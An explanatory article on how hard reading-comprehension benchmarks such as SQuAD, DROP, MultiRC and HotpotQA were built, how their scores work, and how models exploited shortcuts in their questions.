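# Hard reading-comprehension benchmarks: how questions are written to be difficult and what the scores measure

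## Reading tests for machines and the trouble with easy questions

In artificial intelligence, reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a given text. A reading-comprehension benchmark is a fixed collection of texts, questions and reference answers, with a rule for scoring. Researchers run a model (a program that has learned from examples) on the benchmark and compare its score with those of other models and people. From about 2018, benchmark designers began to ask for harder questions because models were scoring well on the existing ones in ways that did not look much like reading.

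An invented passage will serve as an example:

> The Harlow ferry opened in 1891 with two boats. Fire destroyed the older boat in 1904, and the company bought three more the next spring. Its owner, Ada Finch, sold the business in 1912.

Anyone who can find the words "sold the business in 1912" in the passage can answer "Who sold the business in 1912?", because the name Ada Finch is beside them. The answer to "How many boats did the company own at the end of 1905?" is four, which appears nowhere in the passage, so the reader has to calculate it (two, minus one, plus three).

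### SQuAD and its two scores

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), set the pattern for the field. Its 107,785 questions, on 536 Wikipedia articles, all have answers that appear in the text, like the question about Ada Finch. Crowd workers, people whom an online platform pays by the task, wrote the questions. Each worker spent about four minutes on a paragraph and wrote up to five questions, highlighting the answer to each as a span, a continuous stretch of words in the paragraph. The interface blocked copying and pasting, reminded workers to use their own words and encouraged them to pose "hard questions", but nothing enforced the request for difficulty.

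Spans are easy to score because a program can compare two strings of words. They also rule out any answer that the paragraph does not contain, such as the four boats.

SQuAD has two scores. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer after simple normalisation, which here means ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives credit for partial overlap. It treats the model's answer and the reference answer as unordered bags of words. Precision is the fraction of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, recall is the fraction of the words in the reference that also occur in the model's answer, and

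F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model answers "the owner, Ada Finch" and the reference is "Ada Finch". Without the article and the comma, the model's answer has three words, two of which match the reference. Precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1), or 0.8. The exact-match score is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, usually written as a percentage.

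To get a human score, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two further answers to each question in the held-out parts of the dataset and graded one person's answer against the others'. People reached 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 (papers on version 1.1 of the dataset quote 91.2 F1). Most of the mismatch came from inessential words, as when one person marked "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". The human score therefore partly measures how consistently people choose which words to include, and a model that learns the workers' highlighting habits can exceed it without reading better than a person.

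Models passed it quickly. SQuAD's own baseline, a statistical classifier with hand-designed features, scored 51.0 F1. *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) described BiDAF, a neural network that compares the words of the passage with the words of the question in both directions. A group of twelve trained copies reached 81.1 by December 2016. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described a model that first learns general patterns of language by filling in missing words in books and Wikipedia, then trains on the benchmark's own questions. A group of BERT models with some extra training data reached 93.2. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's design but trained it longer on about ten times as much text. A single RoBERTa model reached 94.6 on SQuAD's development set, which left later models very little to gain.

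### Matching words instead of reading

A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability its makers claim it measures. A high score on SQuAD is good evidence of reading only if a model could not easily get it through shortcuts, which are patterns in the data that yield correct answers without the intended reading or reasoning.

*Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) gives an example of a question that a program can answer without connecting information across sentences. The question is when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. One sentence of the passage mentions building activity in palaces and churches, and another lists examples with their dates, including that church, 1688–1692. A careful reader connects the two sentences, but a program can get the right answer by recognizing that "when" calls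 for a date and looking for one near words from the question, such as the church's name.

Weissenborn and colleagues built a small network, FastQA, around this rule. Adding one feature to a plain network, which marked whether each passage word also occurs in the question, raised its F1 from 58.2 to 71.8. The finished system scored 77.1 on the test set, about the same as a single BiDAF model at 77.3. When they checked 50 of its correct answers by hand, the rule was enough to produce 44 of them, though the network may have done more than apply it. The errors are stronger evidence that it used the rule, because about 35 of the 55 they examined came from applying the rule where it fails. For example, when asked which religion the Yuan government discouraged in order to support Buddhism, the system answered "Tibetan" instead of Taoism.

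If models work this way, a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it should mislead them. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) describes a procedure for producing such sentences. It starts with a SQuAD question, such as "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", and replaces names, numbers and descriptive words with similar terms or opposites, so that ABC becomes NBC and domestic becomes foreign. It then picks a false answer of a suitable type from a fixed list and combines it with the altered question to make a statement, in this case "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the correct answer. The surviving sentence is added to the end of the paragraph that the model has to read.

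When Jia and Liang added a sentence to the passage for each of 1,000 SQuAD questions, the average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four systems they studied most closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers were taken from the added sentence. The drop is somewhat inflated because the procedure tries up to five versions of the sentence against each system and keeps the one that gives the lowest score. Human scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under the same procedure, largely because of ordinary mistakes. When one version was chosen at random instead, human scores fell by 3.4 points, but the score of a group of BiDAF models fell by 33.

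Training on such examples helped less than it first seemed to. A retrained BiDAF recovered to 70.4 but fell to 39.2 when the added sentence moved to the start of the paragraph and the false answers came from a new list, apparently because it had learned to ignore the last sentence. All sixteen systems predate BERT, so these figures apply to the methods of 2016 and 2017.

A cruder check is to hide part of the input and see how much a model can still answer. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained existing models on data with either the passages or the questions replaced by random ones. On bAbI, a set of twenty tasks built from machine-generated stories, a model without the real question scored above 50% on fourteen tasks. On one task, a model without the real passage scored 91%, compared with 93% when it had both the real passage and the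 real question. They also tried the Children's Book Test, which gives twenty sentences of a story and asks for a word missing from the next. For two of the four kinds of missing word, a model given only the last of the twenty sentences did as well as one given all twenty.

Kaushik and Lipton judged SQuAD unusually well designed, because a model that scored 79.1 F1 with both the passage and the question scored 4.0 without the real passage and 14.8 without the real question. Their judgment is compatible with the collapse in scores that Jia and Liang found. A model needs both texts to match the question's words against the passage, so hiding either one prevents this shortcut as well as actual reading. The 4.0 was also partly due to the set-up, in which the model had to pick a span out of shuffled answers padded with random words.

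In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) looked for questions in twelve datasets that could be answered by shortcuts. They counted a question as hard if a baseline model earned no credit when the question was cut to its first two words, such as "When did", and the answer was not in the passage sentence that shared the most words with the question. In SQuAD, 76.3% of the questions had their answer in the most similar sentence, and only 15.7% counted as hard. The BiDAF model scored 77.2 F1 on all the SQuAD questions and 45.2 on the hard ones.

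Some of that gap exists because BiDAF's own failures helped to define "hard". The effect is clearest on MCTest, a multiple-choice dataset, where the baseline model scored 4.3% on the hard subset, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The hand annotation is better evidence. Sugawara and colleagues labelled 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset without knowing which were which. Among the sound SQuAD questions, word matching was enough for 59% of the easy ones and 22% of the hard ones, while 23% of the easy ones and 48% of the hard ones needed outside knowledge.

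### What harder questions are for

Findings like these, together with the rising scores, gave designers three reasons to ask for harder questions.

The plainest reason to write harder questions is to leave room above current scores. A few months after SQuAD appeared, *NewsQA* (2016) reported that the best published system scored 77.8 F1 on it, against 90.5 for humans, and cited the speed of that progress as a reason to build more difficult datasets. Researchers cannot rank new models on a test where all of them score 94, and in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) say a benchmark is useful only if it can separate current and near-future systems. Designers also want to remove shortcuts, so that a correct answer is better evidence of reading. They may also want to require a particular skill, as with DROP (2019), whose questions call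 for operations such as adding, counting and sorting.

A single hard question often does not serve all three purposes. Anything that lowers scores leaves room for improvement, including obscure wording. A weak model may get "Which vessel did the conflagration consume?" wrong, but the question tests little besides vocabulary. "What happened to the company after the fire?" is worse. The company bought three boats and later changed owners, so a model can give a correct answer and still lose the point because the writer had the other one in mind.

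Some questions in real datasets are ambiguous or can't be answered from the text supplied. In the 2018 annotation of SQuAD, four of the thirty hard questions were ambiguous, compared with one of the thirty easy ones. These numbers are small, and in NewsQA the easy questions were more often ambiguous, so harder questions are not always more ambiguous. In QAngaroo, which builds its questions from a knowledge base and Wikipedia articles, the supplied text did not reasonably support the answer to thirteen of the thirty hard questions, so better reading would not have helped a model answer them.

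A question written to test a skill can also be answered by a shortcut. If the answer to most of the counting questions in a dataset is "two", a model that always answers "two" will do well on them without counting. Letting writers see a model's answers and keep only the questions it gets wrong doesn't ensure that the questions test the skill, since a model can get a question wrong because the question is flawed.

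Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, think that looking for difficulty is the wrong way to start designing a reading test. They compare it to training as a sprinter by picking whichever gym exercises look hard. They argue that reading tests exist to serve applications, such as following a patient's history or a legal complaint. An application needs particular content from a text, regardless of how many steps of inference, if any, it takes to get it. People who write questions also tend to skip whatever seems obvious to them, which may be what a machine has failed to understand.

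"To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension" proposes that test designers first list what a reader should understand from a given kind of text, then write questions to cover it. For stories, it offers a "template of understanding" with four parts: where people and things are, what happens in what order, how events cause other events, and why characters act as they do. In a story about a dog that runs in from the rain, the required content includes the fact that the dog ends up indoors and that most dogs would rather not get wet, both of which a writer looking for tricky questions would be unlikely to think of.

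A pilot test used 201 new multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese school students. XLNet, a 2019 model from the same family as BERT, had scored about 82% on RACE's own questions but scored 37% on the new ones. Random guessing would have scored 15%, and two human readers averaged 96%. Each group of questions covered the same fact in different words. When credit required answering every version correctly, XLNet's score fell to 20% and the readers' average fell only to 93%.

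This is good evidence that a 2019 model could do well on a school examination and still miss basic facts of a story. It is weaker evidence for putting content before difficulty. The writers filled the wrong options with words from the passage, especially words that stood near those of the question. Jia and Liang set much the same trap, and it may explain some of the gap. The pilot also covered only two stories and one model. The argument for putting content first does not depend on the pilot, though. It leads Dunietz and colleagues to accept benchmarks that target one kind of reasoning as tools for finding and fixing errors, but not as the main measure of whether a machine has understood what it read.

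## How DROP was built, step by step

DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over the content of Paragraphs) is a benchmark that tests discrete reasoning, which means carrying out operations such as adding or counting on facts found in a text. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) kept the arithmetic simple because they were mainly interested in the reading that has to come before it. For example, to work out how many boats a ferry company owned at the end of 1905, a reader must find each event that changed the number and leave out anything that happened later.

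DROP's questions follow a model from semantic parsing, which translates questions into formal queries that a computer can run on a database. Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, had collected 22,033 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables. One question, about a table of the number of nations at each Summer Olympics, asks how many more participants there were in 1900 than in the first year (24 − 14 = 10). Pasupat and Liang got crowd workers to write such questions by showing them one of 36 prompts each time, such as "The question should require calculation". Dua and colleagues intended DROP's difficulty to come from the step of turning prose into a table. They thought that if someone had already done this for DROP's paragraphs, it would be largely the same as the earlier collection, and perhaps a little easier.

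### Passages, writers and rules

They began by searching Wikipedia for passages that narrate a series of events and contain many numbers, because pilot studies had shown that these were the easiest to write complex questions about. History articles and reports of American football games in the National Football League (NFL) were the best sources. They added a sample of other passages with at least twenty numbers and ended up with about 7,000 passages, most of them around 200 words long. Dua, Singh and Gardner (2020), in *Benefits of Intermediate Annotations in Reading Comprehension*, later wrote that football reports made up about 40% of the total. These reports suit the purpose because, much like a table, they list scoring plays in order, usually with the player, the type of play and the distance in yards.

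Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the questions. Each task showed a worker five random passages and asked for at least 12 questions with answers, on any of the five, so workers could skip passages that offered little to ask about. Workers saw example questions from five categories taken from semantic parsing: addition or subtraction, minimum or maximum, counting, selection, and comparison. A task paid $5 and took up to half an hour, so a trained worker earned about $10 an hour. Dua and colleagues first opened the task to all workers in the United States, then limited it to those who did it well.

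Workers could also submit only questions that BiDAF, a 2016 network that had done well on SQuAD, got wrong as it ran in the background while they typed. Dua and colleagues wanted workers to learn from this rule to avoid easy questions. Better models existed by then, but BiDAF performed reasonably well and was the easiest to run as a live service.

However, BiDAF can only copy a span from the passage, and for 45% of DROP's training questions no span matches the answer. BiDAF could not have answered those questions correctly, so they satisfied the rule no matter how easy they were. A worker in a hurry could satisfy the rule by asking for the difference between two numbers, which may help to explain why so many DROP questions ask for one.

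Each worker answered their own questions, and the answer had to be a date, a number, or one or more spans from the passage or the question. Numbers were allowed only if the question named a unit, as in "How many yards did Brady run?" Like SQuAD's spans, these answers are easy to score. But workers couldn't ask questions that need an explanation in the reader's own words, such as why Ada Finch might have sold the ferry business.

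The finished dataset had 96,567 questions. The budget was $60,000, or about 62 cents a question, which included paying other workers to check the development and test questions. Dua and colleagues then divided the passages at random, which put 77,409 questions in the training set, 9,536 in the development set and 9,622 in the test set. They kept all the questions about a passage together, so a model could not be tested on a passage it had trained on. The test set is hidden, according to the public release record, Allen Institute for AI's *Discrete Reasoning Over the content of Paragraphs (DROP)*.

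### Two questions worked through

One passage concerns *Untitled* (1981), a painting that sold for $16.3 million, well above its high estimate of $12 million. The question asks how many more dollars it sold for than the 12-million-dollar estimate. The reader has to find the sale price in the passage, take the estimate from either the passage or the question, and subtract:

16,300,000 − 12,000,000 = 4,300,000

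BiDAF found the right fact and answered "$16.3 million", but it could not produce the correct answer, 4,300,000, because that number does not appear in the text.

The other question is "Which kicker kicked the most field goals?" (A field goal is a score made by kicking the ball between the posts.) The passage is a report of a game between Denver and Carolina, and the facts to be found are four field goals scattered through it:

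- Matt Prater, 43 yards
- John Kasay, 39 yards
- John Kasay, 44 yards
- John Kasay, 42 yards

The reader groups the kicks by kicker, counts one for Prater and three for Kasay, and compares the counts to get the answer, John Kasay. BiDAF answered "Matt Prater". The distances don't matter here, but they would if the question asked for the longest kick.

The answer here is a span, so BiDAF could have got it right, and its failure is more informative than its failure on the painting question. The question still has a possible shortcut, because Kasay's name also occurs more often than Prater's in the relevant sentences. A program that picked the kicker named most often would be correct without using the meaning of "field goal".

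### What the questions ask for

Dua and colleagues hand-labelled a sample of 350 questions from the training and development sets to find out which operations they require. The shares below add up to 126% because one question can need several operations. The kicker question, for example, needs both counting and sorting. The example questions are shortened.

| Operation | Share | Example question | Reference answer | BiDAF's answer |
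|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 28.8% | How far above the estimate did the painting sell? | 4300000 | $16.3 million |
| Selection | 19.4% | Which professor helped produce the play, Ivan Boyd or Don Mueller? | Don Mueller | Baker |
| Comparison | 18.2% | Where did Charles travel first, Castile or Barcelona? | Castile | Aragon |
| Counting | 16.5% | Which kicker kicked the most field goals? | John Kasay | Matt Prater |
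| Sorting | 11.7% | (the same question) | John Kasay | Matt Prater |
| Addition | 11.7% | On what date did the army form a battlegroup? (The day after 2 March) | 3 March 1992 | 2 March 1992 |
| Listing several spans | 6.0% | In which three villages did people die? | Kavadarci, Negotino, Vatasha | Negotino and 40 in Vatasha |
| Coreference | 3.7% | How many years after marrying did James Douglas inherit the title? | 10 | 1553 |
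| Other arithmetic | 3.2% | How many of 60,000 adherents remained after a 75% fall? | 15000 | 60,000 |
| Other | 6.8% | What does AFR stand for? | Annual Financial Report | one of the Big Four audit firm |

Coreference means working out that different words refer to the same person or thing, as when "he" stands for James Douglas.

Some of these questions need little or no calculation. "What does AFR stand for?" is a plain lookup, and so is the selection question about the play. They are in DROP because BiDAF got them wrong. The James Douglas question has a different problem, which is its reference answer of 10. In the passage he marries "before 1543" and inherits in 1553, so the gap is more than ten years by an unknown amount, but the reference answer simply subtracts the two dates and ignores the word "before".

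Dua and colleagues also marked the spans of each passage that a reader needs to answer the question. The sampled questions needed an average of 2.18 spans, about 26 words apart, and 20% needed three or more. This is a real change from questions that a reader can answer from one sentence, although a span 26 words away is often no further than the next sentence.

### The first scores

The 2019 results left much room for improvement. They are F1 scores on the test set, using a version of F1 that gives no credit when the numbers in the model's answer differ from those in the reference answer.

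| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Most common answers for each question word | 1.4 |
| QANet with the question hidden | 2.3 |
| QANet with the passage hidden | 8.6 |
| Best semantic parser | 11.5 |
| BiDAF, retrained on DROP | 27.5 |
| QANet | 28.4 |
| BERT | 32.7 |
| NAQANet | 47.0 |
| People (the paper's authors) | 96.4 |

QANet is a 2018 reading-comprehension network that did better than BiDAF on SQuAD. It scored 8.6 on DROP with the passage hidden. Dua and colleagues hoped this was a sign that DROP contains few shortcuts. But this version of QANet could only copy its answer from the question, so it could not simply answer "2" whenever a question began "How many". Dua, Singh and Gardner found that 1, 2 and 3 make up 18% of the training answers. The 8.6 therefore underestimates how much a model could guess from the question alone.

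BiDAF scored 27.5 on DROP, even though the test is made of questions that BiDAF got wrong, because the copy being scored had learned from DROP's training questions. When one trained copy of a model gets a question wrong, the same design with different training may still be able to answer it.

The semantic parsers did badly at extracting information from the text, the step that DROP was meant to make difficult. Dua and colleagues used three automatic methods to turn each paragraph into a table, then ran a parser designed for Pasupat and Liang's questions about tables. They examined 60 questions using the best of the three methods and found that only a quarter of the tables contained the information needed for the answer.

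### How NAQANet produces an answer

NAQANet, the "numerically-aware" QANet that Dua and colleagues built for DROP, keeps the reading part of QANet but changes the output stage to have four parts. A separate classifier selects which to use for each question.

1. **A span of the passage.** The network gives every word in the passage a probability of being the first word of the answer and a probability of being the last.
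2. **A span of the question.** It does the same for the words of the question, which helps with choices such as "Castile or Barcelona".
3. **A count.** It chooses one of the ten labels from 0 to 9. Nothing in this part moves through a list of items and adds one each time, and it cannot answer 10 or more.
4. **A sum.** A program collects all the numbers in the passage, and the network gives each one a plus, a minus or a zero. Ordinary code then adds up the signed numbers.

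*Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (Wallace, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question about how many years passed between a Super Bowl in 1997 and another in 2003. To get 6, NAQANet has to put a plus on 2003, a minus on 1997 and a zero on every other number. It can choose those signs from the words around the numbers, without any information about which year is larger. Subtraction questions, the most common kind in DROP, therefore don't require the network to subtract or even compare numbers.

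The ferry question is harder for this design. The passage has a "two" and a "three", but no "one" for the boat that burned, so adding and subtracting the passage's numbers cannot produce four. NAQANet would have to choose the label 4 in its counting part.

The network also chooses each number's sign separately, which can lead to odd answers. *Giving BERT a Calculator* (Andor, He and colleagues, 2019) describes a passage about Bangkok, home to 55,893 Chinese nationals and 48,341 Europeans. Asked how many more Chinese nationals there are than Europeans, NAQANet put a minus on 55,893 and a zero on every other number, so it answered −55,893 instead of 7,552. Asked in another case when a 15-year war that began in 1683 ended, it subtracted 15 instead of adding it and answered 1668.

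The signed sums brought most of the improvement. QANet scored 43.0 F1 with only the sums added and 32.8 with only counting added. Of 100 wrong NAQANet answers that Dua and colleagues examined, 51 involved arithmetic, 30 involved counting and 23 required outside knowledge or common sense.

Comparison questions do depend on the size of numbers, and Wallace and colleagues found that NAQANet answered them surprisingly well. It scored 89.0 F1 on either-or comparisons in the development set, against 49.2 on the whole set, though guessing between the two options would get about half of them right. On questions about the longest, shortest or largest of something, it scored 67.7, but only 32.0 after the researchers multiplied the numbers in the passages by random values from 11 to 100, which left the correct choice unchanged. NAQANet had learned to rank numbers of the size found in its training passages,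 but it ranked larger ones less well.

### Right answers from wrong calculations

DROP's training data includes the final answer to each question but not the calculation behind it. This saves money, because workers don't have to write out their reasoning, but it makes training less reliable.

In *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, Min, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe a football question that asks how many yards longer Rob Bironas's longest field goal was than John Carney's only one. The correct calculation is 40 − 36 = 4. But the passage also mentions a 41-yard touchdown pass and a 37-yard field goal, and 41 − 37 is also 4. So is 10 − 6, which uses the length of another pass and part of the team's win-loss record. Among DROP's numerical questions, they counted an average of 8.2 calculations per question that give the right answer, and a median of 3,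 considering only calculations with two numbers and one operation.

NAQANet's training accepts all of them. It searches for every way to get the reference answer and then adjusts the network to raise

log Σ P(z)

where P(z) is the probability that the network gives to a calculation z, and the sum covers every z that produces the right answer. Suppose the network gives 41 − 37 a probability of 0.7, and gives 40 − 36 and 10 − 6 a probability of 0.1 each. The total is 0.9. A network that put the whole 0.9 on 40 − 36 would get the same training score, even though only this second network has understood the question. The next adjustment to the first network would mostly strengthen 41 − 37, because that calculation already has most of the probability.

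Min and colleagues tried training on only the most probable of the matching calculations at each step. This can strengthen a wrong calculation, so the method relies on the right kind of calculation recurring across thousands of questions while chance matches do not. In the Bironas example, the network rated the correct calculation, 40 − 36, most probable after 8,000 training steps, switched to 37 − 36 at 16,000 (37 yards was one of Bironas's shorter kicks), and had returned to 40 − 36 by 32,000.

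Across DROP's numerical questions, the change raised the exact-match score of a BERT-based model from 39.7 to 52.8, but a QANet-based model gained only about a point. Min and colleagues checked a sample of 50 questions by hand and found that 92% of the correct answers came from the correct calculation, which is reassuring about the BERT-based model's scores. Wrong calculations seem to have done more harm to learning, since the same model did much worse when trained on all the matching calculations.

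In *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem*, Shao, Shang and colleagues (2021) used the question's wording to choose between calculations. They trained a second model to reconstruct the question from a proposed calculation, then trained the main model on whichever calculation made the question easiest to reconstruct. For example, "How many yards longer was Bironas's longest field goal" should be easier to reconstruct from two field goals than from a touchdown pass and a field goal. On number answers, this method scored 70.3 F1, compared with 68.7 for Min and colleagues' method and 55.6 for training on every matching calculation.

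A more direct remedy is to pay people to mark the evidence. Dua, Singh and Gardner had workers highlight the relevant events for 8,500 DROP training questions, at ten cents each. In one comparison, a model trained on $7,000 of data, with 2% of the money spent on highlighting, scored 1.7 F1 points higher than one trained on $10,000 of questions and answers alone. To test whether highlighting made a model less dependent on common answers, they used a set in which every answer from 0 to 9 was equally frequent. Spending an extra $250 on more questions raised the score on this set from 24.6 to 25.5, while spending it on highlighting raised the score to 28.1. *A Reading Comprehension Benchmark Requiring Reasoning Processes* (2020) labelled 60,000 DROP-based question-answer pairs with the reasoning behind each answer, and required models to supply that reasoning too.

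### What the choices cost

The 64-point gap between BERT and people in 2019 makes BERT look like a much worse reader than it was. Like BiDAF, BERT could only copy spans from the passage. If the test questions resemble the training questions, even a model that did this perfectly would have missed close to 45% of the test questions. On the development set, BERT scored 70.1 F1 on single-span answers, ahead of NAQANet's 64.6, but only 14.8 on number answers.

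Within months, Andor and colleagues got around this limit by training a BERT-based model to select an operation, such as a sum or a difference, and the numbers to use, and then having a calculator compute the answer. With only these basic operations and the digits 0 to 9, the model scored 69.9 F1 on the development set, compared with 33.4 for plain BERT. The finished model scored 80.5 on the test set. Because the calculator did the arithmetic, BERT's task was almost entirely to find the facts and identify what to do with them, which is the ability DROP was designed to test.

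Being able to write any number was not enough, though. In *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020) changed BERT so that it could generate numbers digit by digit without a calculator. They called the new model GenBERT. It scored 49.3 F1 after training on DROP alone. Its score rose to 72.3 when they trained it on computer-generated arithmetic problems and short artificial stories about changing quantities before training it on DROP. BERT's original score was therefore low partly because it could not express most numerical answers and was bad at arithmetic, and neither has much to do with understanding a passage.

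The emphasis on numbers also gave a few question patterns a large effect on scores. About two-thirds of DROP's training answers are numbers. When Andor and colleagues added one more operation, subtracting a number from 100, their development score rose from 69.9 to 78.8. This operation answers questions such as what percentage of the national population does not live in Bangkok (100 − 12.6 = 87.4). The gain of about nine points is larger than many differences between competing models, and it is hard to see it as an equal improvement in reading.

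Because DROP's passages cover so few topics, some of the progress on it may not extend to other texts. For example, *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (2021) points out that GenBERT's artificial stories covered football and history, as DROP does, with similar vocabulary and numbers of similar size. GenBERT also did well on separate sets of arithmetic word problems, but the paper objects that the artificial stories were also structured like those problems.

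Football affects the average score as well. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) divides DROP's numerical questions into 1,862 about football and 3,988 about other subjects. When prompted to break each question into simpler ones, a language model with 540 billion parameters correctly answered 70.0% of the football questions and 79.2% of the others. When prompted to write out its reasoning without this step, it did better on football, at 67.4% against 63.8%. Breaking questions down thus raised the score by about 15 points on other subjects but less than 3 on football, a difference that a single DROP score does not show.

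## Writing questions that need several sentences

DROP's questions often draw on more than one part of a passage, but its rules did not require this. Other designers' main requirement was multi-hop questions, which a reader should be able to answer only by combining facts from two or more places.

Writing a question that mentions two facts is easy, but making sure that readers need both is much harder. "Who sold the ferry company whose older boat burned in 1904?" refers to the sentence about the fire and the sentence about the sale. A reader needs only the sentence about the sale to answer "Ada Finch", because the ferry passage mentions only one company and one sale.

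### MultiRC: asking people whether one sentence is enough

In *Looking Beyond the Surface* (2018), Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues built MultiRC from 871 paragraphs of about 14 sentences each, taken from seven kinds of text, including news, fiction and school science books. For each paragraph, five crowd workers each wrote three to five questions that no single sentence could answer. The workers also gave the correct answer to each question and listed the sentences a reader would need. Khashabi and colleagues kept only questions with two to four sentences listed.

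They then checked whether the remaining questions needed several sentences. They paired each question with each sentence on its list and asked at least three workers whether that sentence alone was enough to answer it. No worker saw two pairs from the same paragraph, so nobody could carry information from one sentence to another. A question failed if a majority said yes for any of its sentences.

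About 3,700 questions failed the check and 5,825 passed. So almost four in ten of the questions that people wrote to need several sentences needed only one, even though Khashabi and colleagues had improved the instructions over two pilot studies. They attributed the failures to honest mistakes. They also ran the check on about 60 MCTest questions labelled "multi-sentence", and a single sentence could answer about half of them.

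One of MultiRC's questions is "What do human children learn by playing games and sports?" One sentence of the paragraph mentions learning to follow rules, and the next adds learning to work together. A much earlier sentence explains that young mammals learn the skills they will need as adults through play. Workers wrote several answer options for each question. Any number of them can be correct, and the model has to judge each one separately. The dataset's website, *MultiRC*, lists eleven options for this question. They include "They learn to follow rules and work together", which is correct, and "only learns to follow rules", which might fool a reader who had seen only one of the sentences.

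The check covers only the sentences that the question's writer listed, so it misses a question that some other sentence in the paragraph answers. For MCTest, Khashabi and colleagues tried every sentence. The check also depends on people knowing whether they could answer. In the first pilot, the workers' judgments often differed from the researchers'. The judgments improved after the researchers changed the instructions to encourage anyone who said yes to guess the answer.

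Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested how much a model's score drops when it sees only part of the paragraph. They trained GPT, a 2018 language model from OpenAI, on MultiRC, where F1 compares the options a model accepts with the correct ones. It scored 68.7 F1 with the full paragraph and 65.3 with five sentences chosen at random. A program that accepts every option scores 61.0, so these scores had little room to differ, and the small difference is weak evidence that most of the text hardly matters.

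A stricter measure is the share of questions for which the model judges every option correctly. By this measure, GPT scored 7.2% with five random sentences, 11.0% with the full paragraph and 28.6% with only the sentences the workers had listed. People scored 56.6%. Much of GPT's difficulty was therefore in finding the right sentences, but it still scored well below people when given them.

### HotpotQA: starting from linked paragraphs

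MultiRC's writers had to find related facts within one paragraph. The questions in *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) connect two Wikipedia articles. In pilot studies, workers struggled to ask meaningful questions about arbitrary sets of paragraphs, so Yang and colleagues used Wikipedia's links to choose the pairs. If the opening paragraph of one article links to another article, the two usually have something in common that a question can use. For example, to find out when Radiohead's singer was born, a reader has to get the name Thom Yorke from the article on the band, then look for his birthday in the article on Yorke. Yorke is the "bridge entity" between the two articles.

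The researchers limited the bridges to hand-picked categories because countries and highly technical subjects had produced poor questions. About three quarters of the tasks used linked pairs of articles. The rest used two articles from one of 42 lists of similar things and called for a comparison. Comparison questions also need careful wording. "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" can be answered from the Iron Maiden article alone, but "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" requires both articles.

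Workers wrote a question about each pair of paragraphs, gave the answer and marked the sentences they had used, known as supporting facts. This produced 112,779 questions. In the standard version of the benchmark, a model receives the two original paragraphs mixed with eight distractors, which are other Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program retrieved because they share words with the question. In a harder version, the model must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

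One question asks which band a member of Mother Love Bone had belonged to earlier, and identifies him only as the musician who died shortly before the band's album *Apple* came out. The reader learns from the paragraph about Mother Love Bone that this was Andrew Wood, and from a paragraph about the album *Return to Olympus* that Wood was the lead singer of Malfunkshun, which is the answer.

For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues sampled questions from the most productive writers instead of using a sentence-by-sentence check like MultiRC's. If most of a writer's sampled questions needed only one paragraph, they put all that writer's questions in an "easy" part of the training set. They also excluded from the development and test sets any questions that a baseline model answered confidently. They examined 100 of the questions left in those sets and judged that only 6% needed just one paragraph.

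But even the Malfunkshun question may not need both paragraphs. The one about *Return to Olympus* describes Wood as "later of Mother Love Bone" and mentions his death in 1990, which is most of what the other paragraph was supposed to add. A reader who saw only that paragraph would very probably answer Malfunkshun. It lacks only the detail that Wood died just before "Apple" came out, and the reader doesn't need that because Wood is the only person the paragraph connects with Mother Love Bone.

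### Why one paragraph was often enough

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) measured how common this was in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*. They trained a BERT model to read the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, the model proposed an answer and estimated how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. This model could not carry a fact from one paragraph to another, yet it scored 67.08 F1 on HotpotQA's development set. In March 2019, the best system on the public leaderboard scored 69.76 F1 on the test set.

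People could also often answer bridge questions without one of the two paragraphs that the questions were meant to require. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 of these questions with the paragraph that contained the answer and the eight distractors, but left out the other paragraph that the question's writer had used. The students scored 82.06 F1. A different group, who saw all ten paragraphs, scored 87.37, about five points higher.

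One of the questions asks for the former name of the animal that the Lomako reserve, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was set up to protect. The intended solution has two steps:

1. Find the paragraph about the reserve, which says that it protects bonobos.
2. Find the paragraph about bonobos, which says that their former name was "pygmy chimpanzee".

But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, and it contains the words "formerly called". A reader who knows only that the question asks for an animal's former name can find the answer there without learning what the reserve protects. If one of the distractors had described another animal with a former name, the question would have needed both steps. Whether a question is multi-hop therefore depends on the supplied text as well as the question's wording.

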